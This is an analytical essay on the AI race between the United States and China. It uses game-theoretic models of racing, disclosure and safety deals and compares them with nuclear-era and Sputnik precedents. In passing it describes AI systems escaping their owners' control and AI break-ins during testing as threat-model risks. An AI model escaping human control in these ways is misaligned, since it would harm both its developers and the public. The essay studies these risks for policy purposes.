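In general, the threshold for q is the extra value of victory over mutual restraint, divided by the value of victory plus the harm from a catastrophe. If victory is worth 30 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 6.7% to 30%. If victory stays at 10 but the harm is 500 instead of 50, as it might be for someone thinking of human extinction, the threshold falls below 1%. Two advisers could therefore agree on how likely an accident is and still recommend opposite policies.

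### What a change of beliefs can do

Nobody knows the real risks of AI, so governments act on the risks they believe in. If the shared-hazard framing persuades leaders that the middle estimates of the risk are closer to the truth than the low ones, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. The competitive-defeat framing works against this by making victory seem more valuable. Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is a fairly clear example. None of this shows that the middle estimates are right, only that believing them would make cooperation easier.

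Both governments have to be persuaded of the danger. If Washington accepts the middle estimates of it and Beijing the low ones, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and once Washington realises this, its best choice is to race too. If Washington accepts the highest estimates instead, it will hold back regardless, and Beijing can win alone. Jervis noticed a related danger, that if a state seems to have no choice but to cooperate, its rival can demand concessions in return for cooperating.

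Leaders might accept that a two-sided race is dangerous but still think they could manage the technology safely alone. With p at 15% and q at only 3%, a government does better by racing if its rival holds back (8.2 against 6) and by holding back if its rival races (−1.5 against −3.25). Game theorists call this Chicken. Each government tries to convince the other that it will never give way, and they may end up in the race that both most wanted to avoid. Leaders therefore have to believe both that a two-sided race is dangerous and that a country racing alone, including their own, could lose control.

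Even if both governments accept the middle estimates, each still needs assurance that the other has. Threats could replace part of the missing trust. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang have proposed that states should stand ready to sabotage any rival's superintelligence project, with missile strikes as a last resort. Racing alone would then be worth much less, because the rival would wreck the project before it was finished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but worry that it would be unstable. If developers learned to keep saboteurs out, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them at a data centre because of a false alarm.

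### Three papers on the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that describe the view they oppose and then change them in three steps.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that AGI brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
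| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two versions are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, the two philosophers say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. This is true only in a strict sense, because racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Only the last step produces a stag hunt, and it depends mostly on the benefits of working together. A sceptic who thinks Washington and Beijing would gain little from cooperation could accept everything the philosophers say about the dangers and still race.

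They may be conceding too much, however. They lower the value of a two-sided race because of the dangers of AI, but they lower the value of racing alone only because they doubt that AGI would bring dominance. If a state racing alone could also lose control, as their own list of risks implies, racing alone should be worth less than 3. The game would then be a stag hunt even without assuming such large gains from cooperation.

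Katzke and Futerman accept two premises from people who want to race: the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about their own survival. They argue that these premises make racing foolish. An AI able to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped. It could give such an advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Like Rendall and colleagues, they also warn of a preventive attack by the rival and a dictatorship at home.

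They conclude that if the chance of any of these disasters is more than negligible, both states would prefer that nobody built it. In the game above, a small chance isn't enough, because q has to exceed 6.7%. The difference comes from their premise that states want only security. If victory is worth no more than mutual restraint, the threshold falls to zero, and any risk is enough to make both states prefer restraint. Real governments probably want more than security. The paper quotes Dario Amodei calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a Chinese official who read that would probably conclude that Americans want more than security.

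Their payoff matrix also contains a slip. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, the matrix gives the 2 to the state that cooperates alone. Cooperation would then always be best, and neither state would need to trust the other. Their argument works only if the state that cooperates alone gets 0.

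The newest of the three papers, by Roussel and colleagues, is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be, rather than how likely. They put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and at zero if the winner put safety first. They measure the severity of a catastrophe against the value of a safe victory, so a severity of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

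Their formulas produce the same three situations as the worked game. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each holds back if the other does. Above about 8.9 times, each holds back regardless. The worked game sets the figure at five, in the middle range. Racing becomes less attractive when winning brings less of an advantage. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the lower threshold drops from about 1.6 to about 0.8.

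In the paper's model, a state that pauses under the moratorium still pursues superintelligence, but with the greatest possible care, and one of the two states eventually wins. The results are therefore better evidence for a slow, careful contest than for a ban. The assumption that enough care removes all risk is also optimistic.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Jervis had warned that leaders can't bind their successors, so a government that trusts its rival's present leaders may still worry about the next ones.

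### Costly signals and cheap talk

A government in a stag hunt needs to know what its rival believes, and it can't find out just by asking. A rival that planned to race would also claim to fear AI and favour restraint, because the other side might believe it and slow down. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, since a liar can make them without penalty. Katzke and Futerman accept that a public promise can be a weak commitment, because a government that breaks it loses some credibility.

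The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied a stronger method, the costly signal, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. This is a step that a sincere state would take but an insincere one would avoid because it would give up too much. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those troops.

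In the worked game, a state may have to give up a lot to send a convincing signal. Suppose both sides will race unless one of them proves its sincerity. A sincere state, which accepts the middle estimates, gets −3.25 from a race and 6 if both hold back, a gain of 9.25. An insincere state, which accepts the low estimates and plans to race as soon as its rival stops, gets 2.25 from a race and 8.2 if its plan works, a gain of 5.95. Only the sincere state would therefore make a sacrifice worth 7. It would end up with −1, which is better than a race but well below the 6 it would get without the sacrifice.

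Steps that would hurt an insincere state more than a sincere one are better. Letting foreign inspectors into large data centres is probably the best example. Any state that did so would give up some privacy, but one with a secret project would also risk losing the project. Even a sincere state might hesitate, though, because inspectors could learn commercial or military secrets. Inspection may also become less useful if developers learn to build powerful systems without large data centres.

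A government could also tell its rival about flaws that its models have found in software used by the rival's banks and hospitals. This could reassure the rival, because a state planning to attack those institutions would want to keep the flaws secret. Around 1960, some American analysts similarly argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since a less vulnerable rival has less reason to panic. However, an insincere state could reveal only minor flaws and keep the most useful ones for itself, and its rival would have no way of knowing.

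Other safety measures are useful but show little about intentions. A company that withholds a model from sale loses revenue but can still use the model internally and train the next one. Z.ai gave up even less by delaying the release of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The exchange of testing methods that Scott Bessent expects could prevent accidents, but a government determined to win the race would also want good tests.

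A call for restraint is especially suspect when it comes from the state that is behind. Roussel and colleagues' model includes a situation they call Subversion, in which the leader fears catastrophe enough to hold back, but the laggard does better by racing because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. A laggard that planned to race while the leader held back would naturally start by proposing a joint pause.

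Americans are mistaken if they take Chinese leaders' calls for cooperation on AI safety as proof of either good faith or a trick, because a country that is behind in AI would make the same proposal whether or not it was sincere.

China could make its calls more convincing by giving up an advantage it already has. For example, it could require its companies to wait for independent safety tests before releasing open-weight models, even though they would lose some foreign users. China could also accept limits that would still apply after it caught up. Offering mutual inspection would be less persuasive, because the leader has more secrets to lose, but offering to let inspectors into Chinese sites first would be harder to dismiss.

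The United States has the opposite problem, because a freeze at present levels would preserve its lead. Limits that applied first to the most capable models, most of which are American, would be more believable, as would sharing techniques for controlling those models.

The two governments can start with something smaller. Jervis recommended dividing a big bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it hasn't. This works as long as no single breach can decide the contest. If one secret advance could bring lasting dominance, as Katzke and Futerman assume, the governments would need to build trust this way before either came close to such an advance.

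## Is a race more dangerous once rivals know they are close?

When Anthropic announced Mythos, the Americans had moved further ahead and Chinese officials now knew it. Either change could have happened alone, if Anthropic had built the model and said nothing, or if a leak had shown China that an old gap was wider than it had thought. The payoff game that produced the stag hunt can't distinguish these cases, because it treats both states as equals. Four other formal models can, but their results differ on whether a close race is more dangerous.

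### Why a small lead can be dangerous

The oldest of the models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

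A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. A team with an enmity of 1, such as a government that regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ, and the enmity between teams, e. The second-place team can overtake only by setting its own safety lower than the leader's by Δ, which gives it an expected value of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e to remove the incentive. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader runs an 80% risk of disaster.

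A team that knows only its own capability can't respond to the gap between itself and its rivals. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one cuts corners. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to the maximum of 1.

When enmity is 1, disclosing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on how close the teams are. If their capabilities are 2.0 and 1.8, the stronger team takes full precautions and wins safely while each team knows only its own capability, but it runs an 80% risk once both know how close they are. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, the stronger team runs a 40% risk before disclosure because its rival might be close. After disclosure, it can see that its rival is far behind, and the risk falls to zero.

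The paper's formulas average over all possible pairs. A team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to a third of the full range of capability when µ is 3, and to the whole range when µ is 1. The table gives the average risk of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
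| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

In the top row, disclosure doubles the risk. When teams know only their own capability, a risky winner appears only if both teams are weak. When they also know each other's capability, a risky winner appears whenever the two are close, which is more common. In the middle row, cutting corners is so effective that weak teams do a lot of it, and disclosure reduces risk among teams that are far apart more than it increases risk among teams that are close.

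Complete ignorance is always safest, but it isn't a practical policy. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that state, because nobody knew which approach would work. Developers now have a much better idea of what their own models can do. Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know, and extra competitors increase it in most cases, so Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams merge or at least become less hostile.

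### How much luck decides

These results depend on an extreme assumption. The team with the highest score always wins, even if its score is higher by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest between two states in which luck plays a part. Each state's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety, but the chance that state 1 wins is:

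exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance produces victory. When m is zero, the result is a coin toss. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the contest becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by giving up some safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private unless decisiveness and enmity are both high. In the case they plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, disclosure lowers the risk until decisiveness (m) reaches 6 and raises it beyond that.

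Luck matters most when rival states know they are close in capability. If luck plays no part, a tiny cut in safety decides the winner, so both keep cutting. Once some luck is involved, the same cut only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, and both quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability expect a wider gap on average, so a little luck changes their plans less.

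Disclosing capabilities may also add little risk. If m is infinite, the older formulas apply to the plotted case and give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

A government that wants to use this result has to guess how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when a field is young and to rise as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 American officials could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they put speed first. AI developers know a lot about improving their present models, but they don't know how to build a superintelligence or whether the first to build one would win everything. Chinese models have followed American ones by months and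 no lead has decided the race, which suggests that decisiveness has been modest so far.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects of disclosure with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it emerged that the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented much of that build-up. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that disclosure can also speed up a race. President Eisenhower had been in no hurry to launch a satellite, but his government rushed once everyone could see that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. A launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January.

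These cases were convenient for the argument, and the danger in the missile race came more from a larger arsenal than from a careless one. They still show that boasting is different from disclosure. Khrushchev boasted to make Washington give up, but he frightened it into racing instead.

Two variations on the model bring it closer to AI. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, before anyone had won the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, each state benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer and the race becomes more dangerous. They also find that a state takes fewer precautions if its rival is less concerned about disasters. If American companies believe that Chinese laboratories are careless, that belief alone could lead them to lower their own safety standards.

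### When a laggard gambles

In both models, a state chooses its precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets two states wait and learn, and finds that a close race can be safer, though the draft is marked as preliminary.

Each state's knowledge of a technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. In every period, each state has some chance of moving up a level. Each also decides whether to deploy the technology, and can choose any version up to the most powerful its knowledge allows. A state that deploys its most powerful version may cause a disaster, with probability δ₀. If it deploys a version one level lower, which it understands better, the probability falls to δ₁. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster gives each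 of them −1. Enmity is always below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A laggard at level 1 facing a leader at level 2 can wait, and probably lose, or deploy what it has and hope. Stafford and colleagues show that its choice depends mainly on enmity multiplied by the chance, L, that an attempt with a level 1 version ends the race in either victory or disaster:

- If e × L is no more than 2δ₁, neither state deploys anything until it is safe.
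- If e × L is higher but below a certain threshold, the laggard stays out until it catches up, and a tie is the more dangerous situation.
- Above the threshold the laggard gambles, and the gap is more dangerous than a tie.

The result holds when δ₁ is low, δ₀ is moderate, and knowledge advances either slowly or quickly enough. In one example, a laggard that gambles has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time. If it catches up first, it can deploy something equally powerful with a 1% chance of disaster, because by then it understands that version better. The leader may also hurry when the laggard is gambling, since winning quickly would end the race before the laggard caused a disaster.

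By this reasoning, a Chinese ministry that feared Mythos might be tempted to use a rough domestic equivalent before anyone had tested it properly. That temptation might go away once the ministry had something as good as Mythos. If China were so far behind that nothing it could deploy would help, it would have no reason to take that risk.

Armstrong and colleagues find that a tie is dangerous because a small cut in safety is enough to overtake a rival. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie is sometimes safer, because a state that has caught up also knows more about what it is deploying. Their result is therefore less reassuring when a laggard catches up by stealing or copying a model. The laggard would gain the capability without the experience of building it, and might understand the new model no better than its previous, weaker one.

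The model's third knowledge level, at which accidents become impossible, is also optimistic for AI. A version without a safe level gave similar results. But where the model has several possible outcomes, the analysis uses the least dangerous one, so real governments could do worse.

### When safer technology invites more risk

Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements do not always benefit governments that share a fear of accidents, because people who feel safer take more risks. If engineers make a technology less likely to fail, a state that would otherwise have waited may deploy it.

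In one example, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can stay out. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the laggard catches up, both use the more cautious version, which has a 5% risk.

If researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, each attempt becomes safer but the overall risk of disaster rises. At 21%, nobody deploys anything while the gap lasts. The leader has a 25% chance of reaching the safe level in each period, and the laggard has a 43% chance of catching up first. A tie then leads to disaster about 9% of the time, so the overall risk is 43% of 9%, or roughly 4%. At 16%, the leader deploys immediately with a 16% risk of disaster. If its attempt fails without causing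 a disaster, the laggard tries next, which brings the overall risk to about 17%.

Modest safety improvements can be dangerous if they prompt governments or companies to release systems they are still holding back, which complicates the argument that every state should share safety techniques that work. Slightly better safeguards might lead Anthropic to release Mythos to the public too soon, or a Chinese competitor to do the same with a similar model. This is much less of a worry for models already on sale. Stafford and colleagues don't oppose sharing, though. If two states are hostile enough to deploy their most powerful systems anyway, better safety can only help, and a large improvement is good even between less hostile rivals.

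### Trading knowledge for restraint

None of these models lets the rivals make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, considers a deal in which the laggard stops its research into the most powerful AI and the leader shares some of its older discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while checking that they don't build bombs.

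Two states play a game with an unlimited number of periods, deciding in each whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Ordinary discoveries are useful immediately, and a state gains more from one that its rival lacks. At some unknown point, a discovery brings transformative AI, which gives the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives its rival an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

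The paper works through a case with these values:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of research, per period | 1 |
| Chance that research yields a discovery | 40% |
| Expected accident cost to each state from one state's research, per period | 0.25 |
| Benefit of an ordinary discovery, per period | 0.9 to a sole owner, or 0.45 each if shared |
| Chance that a discovery brings transformative AI | 10% |
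| Transformative AI, per period | +1 for the winner, −4 for the loser |
| Value of a payoff one period later | 95% of its value now |

Handing over a discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period. Discounted to the time of the transfer, the total loss is 0.45 × 0.95/0.05, or about 8.6. Refusing would avoid this loss once but start a race, with more accidents and some chance that the laggard gets transformative AI first. If the laggard did, the leader's payoff would be lower by 5 in every period afterwards.

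Stafford and Trager describe a "Goldilocks effect" in which the leader shares and the laggard accepts only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share.

A very distant laggard keeps doing research in this case because a 40% chance of a discovery worth about 8.6 gives it an expected gain of 3.4, while research and accidents take away only 1.25. When ordinary discoveries are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind either drops out without a deal or accepts a deal that the leader offers mainly to avoid the laggard's accidents.

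Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. If losing the race to transformative AI carries a penalty of 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has so little to fear that it won't share, however large or small its lead.

Paying the laggard not to race often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. The laggard would fall further behind while it collected the payments, and eventually the leader could stop paying without fear of a race. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money, or would start racing before it was too late. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to race if the leader breaks its promise.

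The deal can sometimes work without inspections. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret but may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would do serious harm. In another, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. Both versions work for fewer combinations of parameter values than the original.

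Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. The American and Soviet draft would have banned the spread of nuclear weapons without offering much in return. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. About 40 countries are now capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. But alliances explain part of that gap, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

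The deal has a more serious gap when applied to AI. In the model, accidents come from ordinary research, and transformative AI is only a prize. If the main fear is that the winner will lose control of that AI, clearing the leader's path does not remove the danger. The deal also requires the laggard to accept permanent second place, which Beijing has given no sign of doing.

### Advice for a government that has been overtaken or matched

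A government that has just been overtaken should find out how far behind it is before deciding to hurry. If the gap is large, it gains little by rushing. If the gap is small and the government has something it could deploy, Stafford and colleagues expect the worst gambles, so this is when it should be most suspicious of its own proposals to skip testing. This may also be its best time to bargain, because its ability to catch up makes the leader willing to offer concessions.

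A leader that has just been matched is tempted instead to cut precautions to stay ahead. If it thinks small leads will decide the contest, it has some reason not to publish exactly how capable its unreleased models are. It can still tell its rival about accidents and safeguards that work. Joint evaluations need similar care, since a test for dangerous abilities also reveals who is ahead. If luck still matters a lot, or if the rival wrongly believes it is close, openness is safer. Openness also helps each side detect and punish cheating, a benefit that models of one-off games leave out.

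This advice depends on the models' assumptions. Three of the four models focus on two players, and all four treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. But a government can control how careful its companies are only indirectly, and OpenAI and Anthropic race each other as well as China. Stafford and colleagues got similar results with three players, while Armstrong and colleagues found that going from two teams to five could make a risk-free race dangerous.

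These models also assume that the players know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds and agree about it. American and Chinese institutions don't agree, and neither side has good estimates of it. A government that underestimates the danger would take more shortcuts than the models predict while believing it was being careful.

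## How have governments responded to rivals' breakthroughs?

Governments responding to a rival's breakthrough have usually had poor information and a public demanding an answer, whereas the players in formal models can work out their best move in advance. In three of the five cases below, the United States was reacting to a Soviet or Chinese success. In the other two, the Soviet Union was reacting to the American atomic bomb and China to Mythos.

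| Breakthrough | Who reacted | How leaders described it | What they did within a year | Joint measures that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, 1945 | Soviet Union | A way to frighten people with weak nerves | Started a crash bomb programme and countered the Baruch Plan | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 |
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | United States | Expected, and a reason for international control | Ordered work on the hydrogen bomb | The same agency, then a partial test ban in 1963 |
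| Sputnik, 1957 | United States | No new threat | Created NASA and spent more on science | UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | United States | A "wake-up call" for industry | Restricted its use and planned for "global dominance" in AI | None within a year |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | China | A shared challenge, and later a threat to Chinese infrastructure | Sought talks and drew up possible retaliation | Talks agreed in May 2026, incident channel in September |

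### The American bomb and the Baruch Plan

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Moscow about the American atomic bomb project and negotiate controls before anyone had a bomb. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the meeting mainly led Roosevelt to think Bohr might be a security risk.

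Stalin started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, the month the United States bombed Hiroshima. In public he dismissed the weapon, telling a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

The Americans then drafted an offer far more generous than anything the United States or China has proposed for AI. In March 1946, a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer suggested that a UN authority own the raw materials for bombs and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

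Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, changed it before doing so. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threaten violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed nothing comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans didn't know how far Soviet scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium the country had. Wallace argued that Baruch was asking the Soviets to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

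Baruch put the shared-hazard framing about as strongly as possible in June 1946, when he told the UN that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead". But Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov called his plan a device for maintaining the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. Each government wanted the other to go first, and the Soviet plan required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, at a time when only the United States had any.

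*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded from this failure that a proposal won't look fair to a country's rivals if it locks in that country's technological advantage. Baruch's stages fit that description. But better terms might not have saved the plan. In November 1946 Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether, but this was probably a debating move. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his.

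Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946 the Americans were also negotiating only for propaganda. They doubt that any inspection scheme could have worked, because one thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. The UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained, and its veto in the Security Council blocked the plan.

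### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, earlier than most American military planners had expected. Truman announced the test on September 23 without calling it a defeat. In his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), he said that his government had always taken this possibility into account and that the test showed once again the need for enforceable international control. His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told reporters the same day that the news should surprise nobody, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *American Policy* (1949).

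Meanwhile, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, was reviewing all its work, particularly on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". In a memorandum published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that one such bomb could obliterate an area of 100 square miles or more, and that the question of building it had a long history. The Soviet test gave supporters such as the physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon a much stronger argument for a bomb they already wanted.

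The General Advisory Committee (1949), which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on scientific matters, met on October 29 and 30. All eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to develop it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a rival's test from a distance, so the pledge might work without inspectors.

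When Truman announced the Soviet atomic test in September 1949, he used the need for international control as a reason to negotiate. Within two months, senior advisers had given him a detailed proposal for treating the problem as a shared hazard. He rejected it, and by January he was treating the lack of international control as a reason to build. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) records that on January 31, 1950, he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

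The pledge might have failed anyway. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. In 1952 another panel of American advisers suggested postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and proposing a mutual ban on such tests, but the United States tested the bomb that November. The United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 100 nuclear weapons in 1949 and more than 10,000 ten years later.

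### Sputnik

President Eisenhower tried to play Sputnik down. Five days after the launch, he told reporters that the satellite itself didn't raise his apprehensions "one iota", and he denied that the American satellite programme had ever been a race.

Eisenhower had reasons for his calm about Sputnik that he couldn't give in public. American U-2 aircraft had been secretly photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, so he knew more about Soviet missiles than his critics did. A senior Pentagon official had also told him that the Soviets had unintentionally helped the United States, which was planning to launch spy satellites. By sending a satellite over other countries, the Soviets had helped to establish a right to do so.

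Eisenhower seemed complacent to people who knew none of this. By November he was giving televised speeches on science and security and had appointed a science adviser. Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the government had set up NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had approved about $1 billion for education in science and other subjects. Eisenhower's refusal to call Sputnik a defeat delayed the competitive response by a few weeks at most.

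In January 1958, President Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes and stop testing missiles that passed through it. The Soviet Union had just moved ahead in those missiles, so a halt would have suited the United States. Moscow replied that it would consider a ban if the United States gave up its foreign bases. In 1963 both governments supported a UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit, and a treaty followed in 1967. By then both had more practical ways to deliver a bomb, so neither gave up much by agreeing.

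### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model worked through problems step by step and performed about as well on many tests as OpenAI's best public system, apparently at a much lower cost. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. Trump told House Republicans that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry to concentrate on competing to win. He also said that cheaper methods would be good for the United States.

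Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on the day R1 came out. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saying that R1 showed Trump was right to do so, because Biden had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Trump had promised to revoke the order during his campaign, so R1's release can't have caused the decision. Like the supporters of the hydrogen bomb, Sacks was using a rival's success to defend a policy he already favoured.

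American officials quickly restricted DeepSeek. The Navy told its personnel not to use the app, Texas banned it from state devices on January 31, and offices in the Commerce Department banned it from their devices in March. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to stop all trade in AI technology with China, but it didn't pass. The main worry was that the app would send Americans' data to the Chinese government.

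Few American officials, if any, described R1 as a danger to both countries. They could have made that case, since anyone could download the model and researchers quickly found ways around its safeguards. American officials later tested DeepSeek's models for security flaws without China's involvement. This may be partly because some of Trump's advisers didn't take the most extreme danger seriously. Sriram Krishnan, for example, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

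In July the administration published an AI Action Plan whose first line said that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Experts were just then gathering in Shanghai for an AI conference, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there complained that the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The two governments held no formal talks on AI risks that year.

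### Claude Mythos Preview

Chinese reactions to Mythos began with Anthropic's decision to give no Chinese company access. The research firm IDC China warned that this could open a "generational gap" in defences between China and the West, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. At a meeting in Singapore, someone from a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's delegates to give Beijing access, and they refused. The request wasn't official, but it alarmed the White House's National Security Council, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Ukrainian site Highload. Some American officials saw this request for help with defence as proof that Beijing would use any channel to get the best American models.

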